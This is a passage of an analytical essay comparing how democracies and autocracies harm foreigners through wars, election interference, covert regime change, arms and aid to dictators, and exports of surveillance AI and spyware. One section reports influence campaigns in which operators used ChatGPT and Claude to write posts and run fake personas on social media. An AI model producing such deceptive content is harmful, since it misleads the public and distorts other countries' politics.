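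In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction. The episode fits the argument for open institutions, because officials disobeyed the president only on a small scale and investigators found out within a few years. The Soviet programme was vastly larger and lasted until the state was collapsing. But open societies can also keep large programmes secret. The United States hid the atomic bomb project from its public during the Second World War, although more than 100,000 people worked on it.

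Other cases support the comparison between the two superpowers, which cannot establish a rule by itself. Britain gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in the 1950s. Imperial Japan, where the military dominated the government, spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States later protected the Japanese scientists from prosecution in exchange for their data. Democracies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, but dictatorships carried out the best-documented state nerve gas attacks since then, in Iraq during the 1980s and in Syria under Bashar al-Assad. Democracies have had a better record than authoritarian states since 1945 with weapons that governments can make in secret and that most people abhor.

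### Recent wars

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 closely fits Weeks's account of personal rule. Vladimir Putin decided on it with a handful of advisers, and several senior officials looked surprised by how far he meant to go. He then tried to deter Ukraine's supporters with talk of nuclear weapons. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco 2024) cites reporting that the American government believed Russia was close to using a tactical nuclear weapon in the second half of 2022. Russia did not use one, and outsiders do not know how close it came.

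Democracies have also used force on a large scale. In January 2026 American troops raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Maduro was an autocrat who had claimed victory in an election he almost certainly lost, but Venezuela had not attacked the United States. President Trump did not ask Congress for permission first. The United States also attacked Iran in 2026, after bombing its nuclear sites the previous June. Israel, another democracy, responded to the Hamas massacre of October 2023 with a war in Gaza that killed more than 60,000 Palestinians, according to the territory's health ministry. These cases count against the idea that democracies seldom use force, but they don't contradict the democratic peace, because none of the targets ruled democratically.

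China has done much less fighting. Its troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a brawl on the Himalayan border in 2020, and its coast guard has rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them. China has put the most pressure on Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that it claims as its own. Since August 2022, the Chinese armed forces have repeatedly held large exercises around the island, including practice for a blockade, and Chinese military aircraft fly near it almost every day. China has not attacked Taiwan, but it has never ruled out using force.

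Judged only by wars since 1980, the United States has been much more dangerous to foreigners than China. This comparison does not show how much their political systems mattered, because the two countries also differ in most other respects. The United States has bases and allies on several continents, and for most of that period no rival could stop it. China has 14 land neighbours, several of them well armed, and its navy was weak for most of the period.

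Comparing a country before and after its government changed removes some of these differences, but usually not all. Germany and Japan became democracies after 1945 and have started no wars since, but they had also lost a world war and come under American protection. Russia became more aggressive abroad as Putin dismantled its young democracy, but it had also recovered from the poverty of the 1990s. It had already fought a brutal war in Chechnya under Yeltsin, an elected president.

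Taiwan may provide better evidence about China than the past four decades do, because the Chinese government badly wants the island and is becoming strong enough to try to take it. Continued peace would still be hard to interpret, since China might hold back for fear that an invasion would fail or that the United States would intervene.

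## Interference in other countries' elections and governments

A government can harm foreigners without sending an army by helping to choose or remove their rulers. It may try to help or hinder a candidate or party in another country's election (partisan electoral intervention) or secretly try to replace the government (covert regime change). Critics of the United States often cite two counts of such acts, both of which include many American cases. The counts are careful, but they cover very few states.

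### Levin's count of election interventions

Political scientist Dov Levin searched for every attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to sway a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. He reports 117 cases in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016), 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia.

An act counted as an intervention only if it was meant to help or hurt one side in a national election for the executive and carried a significant cost or risk, usually for the country that intervened. Secret campaign money and public threats to cut off aid counted, but praise for a candidate, ordinary election monitoring and money meant to make an election fair did not. In Thailand in 1969, for example, American officials secretly gave millions of dollars to one party, and the records of the committee that approved the money show that it wanted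 to improve the party's chances. The American intervention in the Philippines in 1953 included drugging a candidate just before a major press conference. The Soviet Union gave up a military base in Finland to influence the country's 1956 election.

Levin began his list of American cases with two collections by critics of the CIA, which he checked against congressional investigations, declassified histories and diplomatic records. For Soviet cases he relied mainly on notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, made over 12 years and smuggled to the West. He searched three newspapers, one of them British, for open interventions. He required strong evidence for secret ones, such as an official admission, government documents or testimony from a reliable official who had taken part. He stopped at 2000 to allow time for evidence about recent operations to emerge.

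Levin counted 937 competitive elections in the same period, or 938 in a companion article. Dividing 117 by either number gives one in eight, but he reports that the two powers intervened in one in nine. Two adjustments appear to explain the difference. The powers backed opposite sides in seven elections, so the 117 interventions took place in 110 elections. Four of the 110 were not competitive by Levin's definition, usually because a major party withdrew at the last moment. That leaves 106 out of 937, or 11.3%.

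Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* estimated the effect of American and Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections by comparing governing parties' vote shares in 698 elections, controlling for economic growth, the previous result, the number of parties and other influences. An intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average, and open interventions worked better than secret ones. A shift of that size from winner to loser would have changed the result of seven of the 14 American presidential elections he considered. The estimated effect was 3.1 points for American help and 3.3 for Soviet or Russian help, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

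These estimates do not come from an experiment. Levin argues that great powers avoid backing candidates who have little hope of winning, while candidates who are sure of winning refuse foreign help because it would leave them with awkward obligations. Interventions therefore tend to happen in close races, where a few percentage points matter most.

Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the data on election interventions to 2014 and added 37.4% more cases, bringing the total to about 160. Although the period covered grew by only 25.5%, the increase is not evidence that interventions became more common, because Levin also searched again for cases from before 2001 that he had missed. He found no sign that the interventions' effect on votes had changed since the Cold War. By November 2024, he had identified more than 180 interventions since the Second World War, according to HKU Bulletin's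 *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024).

### Secret attempts to replace governments

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, identified 64 secret and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She told the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she included a secret case only if at least three government documents supported it. A single case could cover years of activity, such as the assassination plots, coup plans and failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba between 1960 and 1968. Sixteen of the 64 secret cases were attempts to decide elections, which overlap with Levin's count, so adding the two totals would count some cases twice.

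The side that the United States backed came to power in 25 of the 64 secret cases, or 39%. Open attempts succeeded about two-thirds of the time, according to a discussion of the book in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021). Success depended heavily on the method. American-backed parties won in 12 of the 16 election cases, but only four of 35 attempts to arm rebels brought them to power. The success rate was also higher against America's own allies (70%) than against non-aligned states (43%) or allies of the Soviet Union (about 10%), and O'Rourke found that democracies were easier targets. The operations therefore worked best against the governments that threatened the United States least.

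More than half of the leaders whom the United States installed later lost power violently. Countries where it tried to replace the government became more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing by their governments, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Existing instability may explain part of this link, since plotters look for unstable countries. The United States gained little. According to Rovner and colleagues, the new governments were no less likely to get into a military dispute with the United States over the next decade than governments it had left alone. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to get into one.

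The domestic restraints that are supposed to make democracies safer worked poorly in these cases. O'Rourke found that presidents and their advisers made the decisions, sometimes against the advice of CIA officers who knew the country better. Several presidents went ahead after being warned in internal studies that such operations rarely worked. Voters could not punish a president for operations they had not heard about. Congress took more interest after the Senate investigations of the mid-1970s, but O'Rourke thinks it exerted little control for the rest of the Cold War.

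Publicity might not have helped much. Levin found that American leaders usually ignored how their own public might react, even when they intervened openly in an election, because few Americans noticed. Surveys mentioned in the HKU Bulletin suggest that citizens do not object when their own government meddles abroad, even if another power has done the same to them.

### Italy in 1948 and Chile from 1970

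Italy held its first parliamentary election under its new constitution in April 1948. Communists had just seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and the Italian Communists and their Socialist allies had a real chance of winning. The US government warned Italians that it would stop aid if the left won, and it backed Italy's claim to the disputed city of Trieste. The CIA secretly paid for the campaigns of the Christian Democrats and other parties, while the Soviet Union supported the Communists. The Christian Democrats won 48.5% of the vote and the left 31%. Palmiro Togliatti, the Communist leader, blamed the defeat on "brutal foreign intervention".

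The Christian Democrats won by about 17 points, so an intervention with the average effect Levin found would not have changed which side came first, although without it they might not have won a majority in parliament. Defenders of the intervention can say that it helped a democratic party against one loyal to Stalin. Italy remained a democracy in which the Communists could organise and win seats. But the United States kept intervening after the emergency had passed. Levin counts eight American interventions in Italian elections, more than in any other country.

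The United States worked against an elected president in Chile. The CIA helped pay for the campaign that defeated the socialist Salvador Allende in 1964, and in 1970 it spent money on propaganda against him. The Soviet Union supported him. Allende came first in the September 1970 election with just over 36% of the vote, so the Chilean congress had to choose between the top two candidates. President Nixon then ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking office, by a military coup if necessary. The main obstacle was General René Schneider, the army commander, who insisted that the army respect the constitution. Plotters shot him during an attempted kidnapping in October, and two days later the Chilean congress chose Allende. A US Senate committee later found that the CIA had encouraged the plotting and supplied weapons, though apparently not to the group that killed Schneider.

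Over the next three years the CIA secretly spent about $8 million in Chile, mostly on opposition parties and newspapers, while Washington restricted credit to the country. General Augusto Pinochet seized power in September 1973. The Senate committee found no evidence that the United States had taken a direct part in that coup, but the United States had tried to cause one in 1970 and had since helped to weaken the government. Allende's economic policies and Chile's deep political divisions also contributed. Pinochet ruled until 1990, and his government killed more than 3,000 people. In 1988 the United States intervened again, this time to help the opposition win the referendum that ended his rule.

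The same democracy therefore protected an elected government in one country and undermined one in another. Anti-communism explains both decisions better than a consistent policy towards democracy does. Both cases were unusual because the Soviet Union was backing the other side in the same election. Levin found only seven elections in which both powers intervened, although American officials have often defended their interventions as a response to Soviet ones.

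### What the counts prove

The counts show that elections, courts and a free press at home did not prevent the United States from interfering often in other countries' politics. They are much weaker evidence that the United States was more inclined to interfere than the Soviet Union, or that democracies in general are more inclined to do so than autocracies.

One difficulty is that American secrets are easier to find. Researchers can use congressional reports and freedom of information requests in the United States, whereas much of the Soviet evidence exists only because an archivist defected. Levin's figures allow a rough check. The number of secret and open cases for each power follows from the percentages he gives:

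| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Secret interventions | 53 | 22 |
| Open interventions | 28 | 14 |
| Total | 81 | 36 |

Open interventions are hard to miss because they work only if voters know about them, and the United States still carried out twice as many of these as Moscow. Unequal secrecy therefore cannot explain the whole gap. For Moscow's overall total to match the American one, Levin would have to have missed 45 of Moscow's secret interventions. He would then have found only a third of them, which seems unlikely given how much the Mitrokhin notes cover.

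A more serious difficulty is accounting for how often each power had an opportunity to intervene. In *'George Washington Must Go'*, Levin argues that a great power usually intervenes only if it fears a candidate whose views it cannot change by ordinary pressure, and if a significant local party is willing to accept its help. In Venezuela in 1958, for instance, the United States learned that the Soviet Union was funding one side but stayed out because the candidate it wanted to help expected to win and refused. Levin tested these conditions mainly on four cases, and nobody has counted all the elections that met them.

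The United States intervened in elections 2.25 times as often as the Soviet Union and Russia, but the number of suitable opportunities each side had is missing and could reverse the comparison. If the United States had 3 times as many, it intervened in a smaller share of them. It may well have had more, because most competitive elections took place outside the Soviet bloc, often in countries with close ties to Washington. But Moscow had few elections to influence in Eastern Europe because it had helped to abolish competitive elections there. Its low count in that region is therefore hardly evidence of restraint, and adjusting for opportunity cannot measure the harm done by abolishing those elections.

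The Soviet economy was also perhaps half the size of the American one for much of the Cold War, so the United States had more money to give foreign parties and more aid it could threaten to withdraw. Relative to the size of their economies, the two powers may have intervened about equally often. Voters in Italy or Laos had reason to care about the total number of interventions, but predicting how an autocracy would behave with American resources requires adjusting for economic size.

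Most other states are missing from both datasets. Levin left them out because he would have needed access to dozens of closed archives, though he notes that Iran probably intervened in Iraq's 2010 election and that Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's leader, did so in Peru and Nicaragua. O'Rourke's book covers only the United States. She says that other countries lack the openness that made it possible, and that the Soviet Union was on the other side in many of her cases. Neither dataset includes interventions by China, so they provide no evidence about its conduct. Levin's data compare one democracy with one rival, and the two differed in much more than their political systems. A proper test of regime type would also need data on Britain and France, which were active in their former colonies, and on smaller democracies that rarely interfere.

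Russia interfered in other countries' politics more often as Vladimir Putin dismantled its democracy. Writing in 2018 for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Lucan Way and Adam Casey listed 27 Russian attempts since 1991 to influence foreign elections, referendums or parties. Three took place in the 1990s under Boris Yeltsin, and 24 between 2000 and 2017. This fits the idea that autocracies interfere more. But Russia's growing wealth may explain part of the increase, as with its wars, and social media made interference cheaper. The collapse of relations with the West over Ukraine may also have contributed, since most of the increase came after 2014.

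### Does it matter whom a state helps?

Defenders of American policy fairly object that simply counting interventions treats help for a democratic party the same as help for a would-be dictator. In Yugoslavia in 2000, the United States supported the opposition candidate Vojislav Kostunica against Slobodan Milosevic, an authoritarian president who had stolen elections before. Levin estimates in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* that the two would have been roughly tied in the first round without this help. Kostunica won outright with 51.7%, and mass protests forced Milosevic to accept the result. Most Yugoslavs who wanted a fair vote probably gained from the interference.

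The defence covers only a minority of O'Rourke's cases. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an essay on an anti-war website, quotes her finding that the United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 secret attempts. Only eight aimed to promote a democratic revolution in an authoritarian state, according to a reader's review on Desertcart's *Covert Regime Change* page. Many of the 44 targeted communist dictatorships, and replacing one dictatorship with another may leave people no worse off. But Washington also supported replacing several liberal democracies with authoritarian governments, as the blog Corps and Coups notes in its account of the book.

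In about 64% of the cases in Levin's data, the country holding the election met a common standard for full democracy, and 38% of all cases were in countries with the highest possible score. Voters in these countries could already choose their leaders. A foreign power that secretly funds one party takes away some of that choice, even if the party is democratic.

Good intentions may not prevent lasting damage either. Levin told E-International Relations that when a secret intervention puts the preferred candidate in office, the risk of democratic breakdown rises significantly. He has also found that secret interventions can increase corruption. Foreign powers may intervene in countries whose democracies are already in trouble, which would explain part of the link. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that secret help for a friendly party strengthens democracy.

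A state can support the electoral process instead of a candidate, for example by paying for observers or voter registration that all parties can use. *Rules and Allies* (2019), a book on foreign election interventions, distinguishes between the two. This distinction gives democracies their best defence against the charge that their interference is comparable to that of authoritarian states, because an authoritarian government has little reason to want fair elections abroad. But the research that PoliSciData summarises suggests that liberal powers may care less about fairness when it threatens their preferred candidate.

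Recent American policy has weakened the defence further. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Trump administration has cut aid for democracy abroad by close to 90%. The administration has also continued to take sides in foreign elections. Before Honduras voted in November 2025, Trump endorsed the conservative Nasry Asfura and warned that the United States would not waste money on the country if Asfura lost. Asfura won narrowly. The warning meets Levin's definition of an open intervention because it was a specific threat by an official in favour of one candidate.

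*Poison Cigars, Propaganda and Coups Litter C.I.A. History in Latin America* (Yuhas, October 2025) reported that the administration had also secretly authorised the CIA to act in Venezuela. After American troops seized President Maduro in January 2026, Trump chose to work with Maduro's vice-president rather than with the opposition, so removing the autocrat did not immediately give Venezuelans the government they had voted for.

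### Russian and Chinese operations since 2014

The 2016 American election is the best-documented case of Russian interference. The special counsel Robert Mueller reported in 2019 that a company in St Petersburg had run fake American accounts on social media, and that Russian military intelligence had stolen Democrats' emails and arranged for their publication. A Republican-led Senate committee confirmed the main findings. Neither inquiry found that Russia had altered any vote counts. Mueller did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired with the Russian government.

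Researchers disagree about whether the operation decided the election. Levin thinks it did, because voters who looked at the stolen documents were more likely to support Trump and many people in close states searched for them. But voters who already disliked Hillary Clinton may have been more eager to read her party's emails, so the link does not show that the emails changed their minds. Way and Casey note that support for Clinton recovered soon after the first release and rose after the second, which coincided with the release of a damaging recording of Trump. They found some evidence of Russian influence on the result in only five of their 27 cases. They also found that Russia's earlier interventions, in former Soviet republics, supported candidates friendly to Moscow rather than autocracy itself. In Ukraine in 1994, Russia's intervention gave an opposition candidate television coverage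 that the incumbent had denied him.

Before Moldova's referendum on joining the European Union in October 2024, police said a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had used Russian money to pay about 130,000 voters. The proposal passed by fewer than 11,000 votes. Two months later, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, and suggested Russia was involved. Romanian journalists then reported that the tax authority had traced one of the campaigns promoting him to a mainstream Romanian party, so it is uncertain how much Russia contributed to his success.

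Official inquiries describe Chinese interference as more selective. A Canadian public inquiry led by Judge Marie-Josée Hogue concluded in January 2025 that China was the most active foreign state interfering in Canada's democratic institutions. Its methods included pressure on Chinese Canadians, false stories in Chinese-language media and support for particular politicians. Hogue found that interference had not decided which party won the 2019 and 2021 elections, though it might have affected the result in a few districts. The inquiry ranked India second. India holds competitive elections, though V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, so its ranking does not fit a simple division between democracies and dictatorships.

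American intelligence agencies judged that China had considered trying to change the result of the 2020 presidential election but decided against it. They later found that it had tried to influence a handful of congressional races in 2022. China has gone much further in Taiwan, where prosecutors investigated local politicians who had accepted cheap trips to the mainland before the January 2024 presidential election. The candidate Beijing most disliked still won. This pattern suggests that China is cautious towards the United States and puts more pressure on people it claims as its own.

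Democracies have run covert campaigns on social media too. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, at a time when Filipinos had few other vaccines. The Pentagon acknowledged the operation. It was meant to weaken Chinese influence, but it put citizens of an American ally at risk.

### Influence campaigns that use AI

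Until recently, a government that wanted to pose online as thousands of people in another country had to hire writers who knew the language. AI models can now do much of this work. A June 2025 report by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described several examples. One network, probably Chinese, wrote social media posts and then replied to them from other accounts to make them look popular. Among its targets was a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. Another campaign, probably Russian, produced German posts supporting the far-right party Alternative for Germany before that year's federal election. OpenAI found little sign that most of these campaigns had reached many real people.

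In April 2025, Anthropic reported a more automated service whose operator used Claude to run accounts for more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X. The model wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, share a post or do nothing. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users on behalf of clients with political aims in several countries, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled the work of states but could not confirm who had paid for them.

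In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools, as part of a larger effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Israel is a probable example among democracies. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 false accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. It concluded that an Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, had most probably run the network. During Israel's air strikes in June, while a real attack on Evin prison in Tehran was still under way, the network posted an apparently AI-generated video of an explosion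 there. The video encouraged people to go to the prison, which could have put them in danger. That danger weakens a possible defence of the campaign, that it opposed autocrats as American help against Milosevic did.

These reports cannot show which kind of government uses AI more for such campaigns. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. American companies have commercial and political reasons to expose Chinese and Russian users, and may never see what the US government does on separate systems. Chinese developers publish far less about misuse of their models, and anyone can run an openly available model without its maker's knowledge. Counts of Cold War operations have the same problem, but private companies now hold much of the evidence.

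It is also uncertain how much AI will increase the harm. In a discussion of O'Rourke's book, Jon Lindsay expected cheaper technology to produce "more attempts at influence yet less influence", because states would try operations they were unwilling to invest much in. The weak results of the campaigns reported in 2025 fit that prediction. But Levin found that great powers usually hold back when no local party will tell them what voters care about and how to reach them. An AI system that could work this out from public posts would make such a partner less necessary, and so weaken one of the few restraints that have applied to both democracies and autocracies.

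## Support for authoritarian governments and exports of surveillance technology

A government can also harm foreigners by helping their rulers stay in power. Dictators need money, weapons and loyal security forces, and both democracies and autocracies have supplied them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union gave Cuba subsidies worth several billion dollars a year. The United States sold the shah of Iran roughly $16 billion of arms between 1972 and 1977, and it has given Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid since the late 1980s. French troops restored Gabon's president to power two days after a coup in 1964. Russian-led troops helped Kazakhstan's government survive mass unrest in January 2022.

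Powerful states also protect client governments at the United Nations. Britain, France and the United States vetoed sanctions against South Africa under apartheid. Russia has vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria, often together with China. Its air force also rescued Bashar al-Assad from likely defeat after 2015. Assad fell in December 2024, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine and did little to save him.

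The United States supplied 43% of the world's exports of major arms in 2020–24, compared with 7.8% for Russia and 5.9% for China, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The largest buyer of American arms was Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, which took 12% of them. That is about 5% of the world total, nearly as much as China sold to all its customers. The analyst Stephen Semler found that in 2022 the United States sold weapons to at least 48 of the 84 countries that one standard classification counted as autocracies. Some of these weapons, such as air defence missiles, are of little use against protesters, but the sales still show a ruler's officers and rivals that a powerful country supports him.

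China supports other governments mainly through credit. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, counted about $2.2 trillion in Chinese loans and grants between 2000 and 2023. The largest recipient was the United States, mostly through commercial lending, so the total is a poor measure of support for dictators. Axel Dreher and Andreas Fuchs found in 2015 that China's aid did not favour authoritarian governments after controlling for other factors. But China gives little weight to how a borrower governs, and it lent Venezuela about $60 billion while Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled the country's democracy.

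### Kirkpatrick's defence of friendly autocrats

In *Dictatorships and Double Standards*, Kirkpatrick (1979) made the best-known argument for supporting some dictators. She blamed President Jimmy Carter for helping to bring down two friendly autocrats, the shah of Iran and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, whose successors were hostile to the United States and, she expected, would be more repressive.

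Kirkpatrick distinguished traditional autocrats from revolutionary ones. She argued that traditional autocrats tolerate poverty and inequality but mostly leave people's religion, work and family life alone, whereas communist governments claim authority over all of these, so people flee them in large numbers. She counted more than a million refugees from Cuba, one for every nine inhabitants, against about 35,000 each from Argentina, Brazil and Chile. She also argued that traditional autocracies depend on personal loyalty to one man, so if the United States forces him out during a revolt, the army and civil service may collapse, and the best-armed rebels will take over. She therefore wanted the United States to press friendly rulers for gradual reform, but not while they were fighting for survival.

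She predicted that such governments would be far more likely to liberalise than communist ones, and named pairs of countries that make the claim easy to check.

| More likely to reform | Less likely | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile | Cuba | Civilians replaced the generals in 1983, 1985 and 1990. Cuba's Communist Party kept its monopoly for decades more. |
| Taiwan | China | Taiwan elected its president directly in 1996. China is still a one-party state. |
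| South Korea | North Korea | South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987. North Korea has never held one. |
| Zaire | Angola | Rebels overthrew Zaire's dictator in 1997. Angola held a multiparty election in 1992, but civil war resumed and the ruling party stayed in power. |

Kirkpatrick was right about every pair except the last, but her broader claim held up much less well. She wrote that history gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves", and within about a decade elected governments had replaced most of the communist ones in Eastern Europe. Nicaragua's Sandinistas, the revolutionaries who had replaced Somoza, lost an election in 1990 and left office. Her supporters can reply that the Sandinistas held that election under pressure from American sanctions and American-backed rebels.

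The Eastern European governments depended on the threat of Soviet troops, and they fell within months once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear he would not send any. The communists of China and Vietnam had won power in their own wars, and their parties still rule. Foreign protection may therefore explain the timing better than Kirkpatrick's distinction between two types of autocracy.

Her success with the pairs also does little to justify American support for the autocrats on her list. Argentina's junta gave up power after losing a war to Britain. Ferdinand Marcos was fighting a communist insurgency in the Philippines when he fled in 1986, after mass protests and the withdrawal of American support. Democracy followed, contrary to what her warning about embattled autocrats implied.

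The argument has returned with the rivalry between the United States and China. Persuasion's *Dictatorships and Double Standards Redux* applies Kirkpatrick's essay to the present and argues that the United States and its allies need broader coalitions against Russia and China.

### Does outside support prolong authoritarian rule?

In a 2020 study of every autocracy that a great power sponsored between 1946 and 2010, Adam Casey found that Soviet clients were less likely to collapse than other autocracies, but clients of the United States, Britain and France were not. Casey argues that the Soviet Union taught its clients to prevent coups, for example by placing party officials and secret police inside the army. Western sponsors preferred more independent professional armies, which could then overthrow the ruler. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley similarly found in a 2017 study that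 coups were more likely in countries that sent more officers for American training.

This is a real difference between democratic and authoritarian sponsors, but it was of limited benefit to people living under American client governments, because officers who overthrew a dictator often became dictators themselves.

The effect of Western aid seems to have changed when the Cold War ended. Thad Dunning (2004) re-examined aid to sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997 and found a small positive link with democracy, but only after the Soviet Union stopped being a rival donor. Before then, African rulers could answer Western demands for elections by threatening to turn to Moscow, so Western threats to cut aid were not believable. By contrast, when Western donors suspended new aid to Kenya in November 1991, President Daniel arap Moi agreed within weeks to legalise opposition parties.

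Sarah Bermeo found a similar change in a study of aid from 1973 to 2010. On average, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratisation only during the Cold War, though strategically important autocracies could still use it to resist change afterwards. Egypt is one such autocracy. When the Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, it exempted military financing for Egypt and Israel. In a separate study of 1992 to 2007, Bermeo found that aid from democracies was often associated with a higher chance of a democratic transition, and aid from authoritarian donors with a lower one.

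None of these studies is an experiment, and donors may choose countries that were already about to change. Still, they suggest that democracies are better patrons when they have no serious rival. With China, they may now face one again. Diego Hernandez found in 2017 that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans to African countries that also received Chinese aid.

### Does China want to spread its system?

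Xi Jinping said in 2017 that China would not export its model, though he also called its path a new option for other developing countries. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2019 that China was making the world safer for autocracy without trying to turn other countries into copies of itself. In her account, the Communist Party mainly wants foreign governments to leave it alone and to support it on matters such as Taiwan, and it will work with elected governments that do.

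Julia Bader (2015) examined whether Chinese state visits, arms sales, aid projects and trade between 1993 and 2008 helped autocrats stay in power. She found little sign that they did, except that autocracies that depended on exports to China lasted longer. But her data end before Xi Jinping took power and before most of China's large foreign lending.

Better evidence of deliberate teaching has emerged since then. In a 2024 report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, Niva Yau examined 795 descriptions of Chinese training courses for foreign officials from 2021 and 2022. Even courses on trade or farming presented Chinese governance as a model, and some courses covered policing and control of the media. The Communist Party also helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains members of six southern African ruling parties. These programmes show that China promotes its methods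 to governments willing to learn them. Citizens of those countries may have fewer freedoms as a result, even though the programmes do not amount to a campaign to overthrow democracies.

### Who sells facial-recognition AI to whom?

China can spread its surveillance methods through trade even if nobody in Beijing plans to. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest dataset on this trade. The economists started with 1,300 sources from a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, confirmed 313 deals, and then searched the websites and press coverage of every company involved. Because the report's compilers were looking for surveillance states, the economists also added companies from a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers from 36 countries and buyers in 136.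 Chinese companies made the most deals, 250, followed by American companies with 215.

The totals are close, but the buyers differ. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies. Beraja and colleagues use the Polity score, an older measure than V-Dem's, to separate mature democracies from other countries.

| Seller | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
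|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies are richer and buy more of most things, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and lasers. China sold those other technologies about equally to mature democracies and to countries that were autocracies or weak democracies. It was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to the second group than this comparison predicts, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such pattern.

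Chinese aid does not explain the tilt in Chinese sales, and American self-restraint does not fully explain it. IBM, Microsoft and Google announced limits on such exports, the earliest in 2018, but a smaller tilt existed before then. Earlier work by some of the same economists suggests that repression in China helped companies there develop a product that other repressive governments wanted. Chinese companies that won police contracts gained access to government data, such as street-camera video, and later became more likely to export.

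The table also shows that autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 deals each, only 3.0 of them with Chinese or American companies. Companies from other countries made nearly two-thirds of the deals. Germany, for example, was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, which link cameras and other sensors across a town. A ban on sales by China and the United States would not affect most of this market.

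Autocracies and weak democracies seem to buy from China when they feel threatened. They were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest, and they also bought more Chinese arms in those years. The surveillance AI imports did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way, and American sales did not rise with it.

Election quality then fell in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the cameras caused the decline. A government tightening its control may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same effort. Similar purchases from the United States were associated with a decline of about the same size, so the buyer's government may matter more than the seller's country, though the US estimate is less certain.

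Only one of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese systems during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported fewer. This difference may be due to chance. If the six transitions had occurred at random among the 44 countries, the heavier importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time. The stronger finding is that China supplies surveillance AI disproportionately to governments that are likely to misuse it, while the United States does not.

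### Spyware from democracies

Spyware reverses much of this pattern. It breaks into a chosen person's phone rather than watching crowds, as facial recognition does. Pegasus, the best-known example, can read messages and switch on the microphone without the owner clicking on anything. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells it only to governments, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export.

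In 2021 a group of news organisations and Amnesty International investigated a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection with Pegasus, NSO's spyware, on 37. NSO denied that the list recorded its clients' targets, and the tested phones were not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how many people were hacked. Other evidence confirms that governments used Pegasus against peaceful critics. Citizen Lab found it on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who had been in contact with Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist Saudi agents murdered in 2018.

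Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot found in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Companies based in Israel or connected to it supplied 56 of the 74.

Democratic institutions eventually responded, mostly outside Israel. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021. In May 2025 a California jury ordered the company to pay WhatsApp about $167 million for hacking its users. A judge later cut the award to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. These measures came years after researchers first exposed the abuse. Israeli voters had little reason to punish their government for licensing exports that harmed foreigners, and the New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used the licences to win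 diplomatic favours.

### Chips and data centres for Gulf monarchies

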